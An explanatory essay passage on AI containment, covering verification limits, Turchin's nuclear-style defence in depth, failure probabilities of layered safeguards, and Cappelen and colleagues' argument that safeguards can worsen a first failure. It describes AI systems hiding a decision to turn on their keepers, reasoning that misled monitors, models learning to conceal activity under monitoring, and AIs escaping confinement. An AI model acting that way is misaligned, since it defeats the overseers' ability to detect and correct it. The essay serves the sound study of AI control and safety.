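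The proof also doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. As Yampolskiy notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), it applies only to the problem of checking arbitrary programs. HaltHarm is plainly dangerous if T counts to ten, and plainly safe if somebody deletes its harmful part. Engineers already prove that some safety-critical software, such as train-scheduling programs, does what it should. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligent AI would have powerful sensors and take the state of the whole world as its input. That is a good practical reason to doubt that people could verify such an AI, but the theorem doesn't prove that they couldn't.

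Restricting the AI's running time makes the problem easier. If T may run for only a thousand steps, anyone can run it and see whether it finishes. In principle, the halting problem is solvable for every real computer, because a machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input and runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But even 125 kilobytes of memory allow 2^1,000,000 states, a number with over 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to build AIs that always stop after a manageable number of steps and are made from parts already proved safe.

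They also describe a filter that makes any AI safe by a given standard, provided the AI always finishes running. A judge program checks each output, and the filter replaces any that fail with a harmless standard answer. This removes the need to predict what the AI will do. But whoever writes the judge must state exactly what counts as harm, and a judge that checks one output at a time may miss a plan that spans many outputs. An agent that calls a language model repeatedly also needs a limit on the whole process, because a limit on each answer doesn't stop the agent from running forever.

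Physical barriers avoid the proof in another way, by removing the AI's ability to take the harmful action that the proof assumes. If a computer has no network connection and no robot body, an AI running on it can't directly attack a power station, so its keepers don't have to predict whether it would ever try. But the AI could still cause harm if its keepers acted on its answers.

Checking an AI becomes too slow to be practical long before it becomes impossible in principle. A network that takes in only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can test them all. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results showing that even simple properties of neural networks can be impractical to verify in the worst case, but adds that this doesn't make every restricted system hard to verify. According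 to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. These terms roughly mean always right, able to settle every case, and fast enough to use.

Even tiny programs can be hard to understand. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. The best candidate with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2021 nobody had yet proved that about 40 other five-state programs would run forever, and mathematicians settled the last of them in 2024. People can therefore come to understand more programs, but understanding all those with five states took decades, and an AI is far more complicated.

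Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate as low as anyone likes, but not to zero. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. In practice, then, the question is how far people can reduce the chance of a mistake.

### Four levels of defence from nuclear plants

Turchin starts from the assumption that every safeguard can fail and asks how many an AI would have to get past. This is defence in depth, which nuclear engineers use because no single part of a reactor is reliable enough. He adapts their levels of defence to AI:

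| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Fuel too dilute to explode like a bomb | Safe goals, and a design that halts when something goes wrong |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger emergency rods when the reaction speeds up | Limits on self-improvement, and tripwires that stop the AI |
| Barriers | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from networks, or a simulated world |
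| Emergency measures outside | An evacuation zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that has escaped |

The first level is partly motivation selection, and the third resembles Yampolskiy's confinement protocol. The fourth is the most speculative. Like the Kill-ASI proposal, it concerns an AI that has already escaped. Turchin's ideas for this level include data that would make the AI halt when it read them, and a second AI with more resources that would hunt the escaped one.

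He puts most of his hopes in the second level. If an AI that has been cooperating decides to turn against its keepers, it has to think of hiding this decision before it can hide it, so the plan should be visible in its reasoning for a moment, perhaps only a millisecond. A simpler AI would watch for such thoughts and stop the system at once. The keepers could also plant decoys, such as an apparently easy way to get more memory, and shut the AI down if it tried to use one.

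When Turchin wrote this in 2021, neural-network AIs did not produce a readable stream of thoughts. Many models now write out their reasoning, which makes the idea easier to try, but the ways it can fail are also clearer. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors, and Großmann cites evidence that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to hide what it is doing.

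Chernobyl is Turchin's main example of what happens when levels are missing or badly designed. The reactor had no concrete containment building, its emergency rods briefly sped up the reaction they were meant to stop, and the disaster began during a safety test. Turchin still finds the record of nuclear power encouraging, because even the worst accidents were about a million times smaller than the explosion a plant's fuel could in theory produce. But a misaligned AI, unlike uranium, might look for weaknesses in its containment.

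He doesn't expect anyone to build his whole system. It could take thousands of people years of work and cost billions of dollars, and new kinds of AI might make it obsolete as soon as it was finished.

### When four layers fail together

If an AI has to get past four layers of protection that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. Turchin calculates that even 30 independent measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). He gives isolation only about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. If one of the four layers fails 90% of the time and the other three are unchanged, the chance that all four fail rises to about one in 1,100.

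These are also risks for a single attempt, and they grow with use, as the risks of repeated upgrades do. Turchin gives the example of an AI that makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 answers. If people ask it only 1,000 questions, they have a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. He therefore wants people to use the most capable AIs as rarely as possible and leave all other work to simpler programs.

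The assumption of independence matters even more. Layers that always fail together, such as AI reviewers that all miss the same attacks, protect no better than one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven ways of training or designing AIs to behave well and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail for the same reasons, such as a sudden jump in the AI's abilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. Either could also defeat physical safeguards.

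Great ability is the most obvious common cause. Turchin warns that multiplying the probabilities can mislead, because a strong enough AI will get through every stage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is able enough to defeat all four layers, and that otherwise they fail independently, one time in ten each. The total risk is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.0501,

or about 5%. This is 500 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the AI is too capable for any of the layers.

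| | If failures are independent | With a 5% chance that the AI can defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| All four layers fail | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| All of eight layers fail | 0.000001% | 5.000001% |
| One layer has failed: chance that the other three fail too | 0.1% | 35% |
| Three layers have failed: chance that the fourth fails too | 10% | 98% |

Four more layers of the same kind would make almost no difference. But a single layer that stopped even the very capable AI half the time would cut the total risk to about 2.5%, and so would halving the chance that the AI is that capable. This is why Turchin considers preventing unlimited self-improvement the most important part of confinement. He guesses that his layers could hold an AI as able as about ten people working together, but not one as able as a thousand, and he admits that the figure of ten is based on intuition.

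When a layer fails, that is evidence that the AI may be able to defeat the others too. In the example in the lower half of the table, one failure raises the chance that the AI is that capable from 5% to 34%. The keepers should therefore stop the AI and find out why the layer failed before relying on the other three, rather than treat the failure as bad luck, repair the layer and carry on.

Safety engineers often draw layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises this model for treating failures as random, and argues that designing a system without the hazard is better than guarding against it. Turchin cites a chemical engineer's version of the same principle, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak." For AI, this would mean using a narrow-purpose program wherever one is good enough.

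In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the Swiss cheese model to humanity's survival. Their four layers are that scientists fail to build extremely powerful AI, that the world bans it, that its goals give it no reason to destroy people, and that people can reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs. Most of the safeguards in Turchin's design belong to the fourth layer, so installing more of these adds only to that layer.

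### Whether safeguards make the first failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that a safeguard that eventually fails can be worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because with the chalk she would climb higher and die from the fall instead of perhaps only breaking a few bones.

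Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen sooner or later. By a failure they mean an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to turn out.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure, so they make AI more powerful when it comes.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

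If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt most ordinary precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

Whether delaying a failure helps depends on how likely the failure remains. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI doubles in power every year, the damage it could do grows in proportion, and a safeguard postpones the first failure by three years. The failure will then do eight times as much damage. If it is still certain to happen, the safeguard has made things worse. But if people use the three years to reduce the chance of failure to below one in eight, the safeguard has reduced the expected damage.

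This is the usual case for capability control, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Every safeguard depends on people and devices that can fail, so its reliability is limited. Doing harm also takes less precision than preventing it. And even if safeguards usually improve faster than the dangers grow, one lapse is enough for a disaster, and the later a disaster comes, the worse it will be.

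These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a failure on the scale of 10,000 deaths is certain. The argument also weakens once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because postponing the failure may then add little to the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has an upper limit, their argument applies only until AI can do close to that much damage, though they think a powerful AI might do worse things than kill everyone.

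The size of the first failure may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If somebody can save only the village, the first attack to succeed will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Saving the village is clearly right, and they agree, but they reply that real cases are less certain because losing the village might have led the town to protect itself.

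That reply depends on people learning from small disasters, and some evidence suggests that they do. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI strengthened its controls. But the attack killed nobody, so it was much milder than a failure as Cappelen and colleagues define it. If people can learn from incidents this mild, they don't have to leave out safeguards and wait to learn from a disaster.

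Many proposed AI safeguards are also unlike the climber's chalk. A cap on an AI's hardware limits its power, as long as its keepers tighten the cap when algorithms improve. A weak robot body reduces the damage when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, unless the measures encourage people to develop more powerful AI faster. One commenter on LessWrong objects that many safety advocates mainly want to pause or halt AI development, which the example of the climber doesn't fit at all. Another commenter admits that the argument does count against their own methods for making AI safe.

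Developers who trust air gaps, monitors and off-switches may go on to build a stronger AI. Turchin has the same worry about his own design, which he compares to helmets that lead motorcyclists to ride faster. He thinks a good containment system might encourage its owners to try more dangerous experiments.

The calculation for four layers shows that this danger is greatest when the layers stop nearly every attempt by a weaker AI but none by an AI able to defeat them all. If the keepers notice only successful attempts, they may see years of apparent safety and then a disaster. They can avoid this by investigating every blocked attempt, because each one gives them much of the warning that a small failure would, without the harm. But they also have to act on the warning, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.
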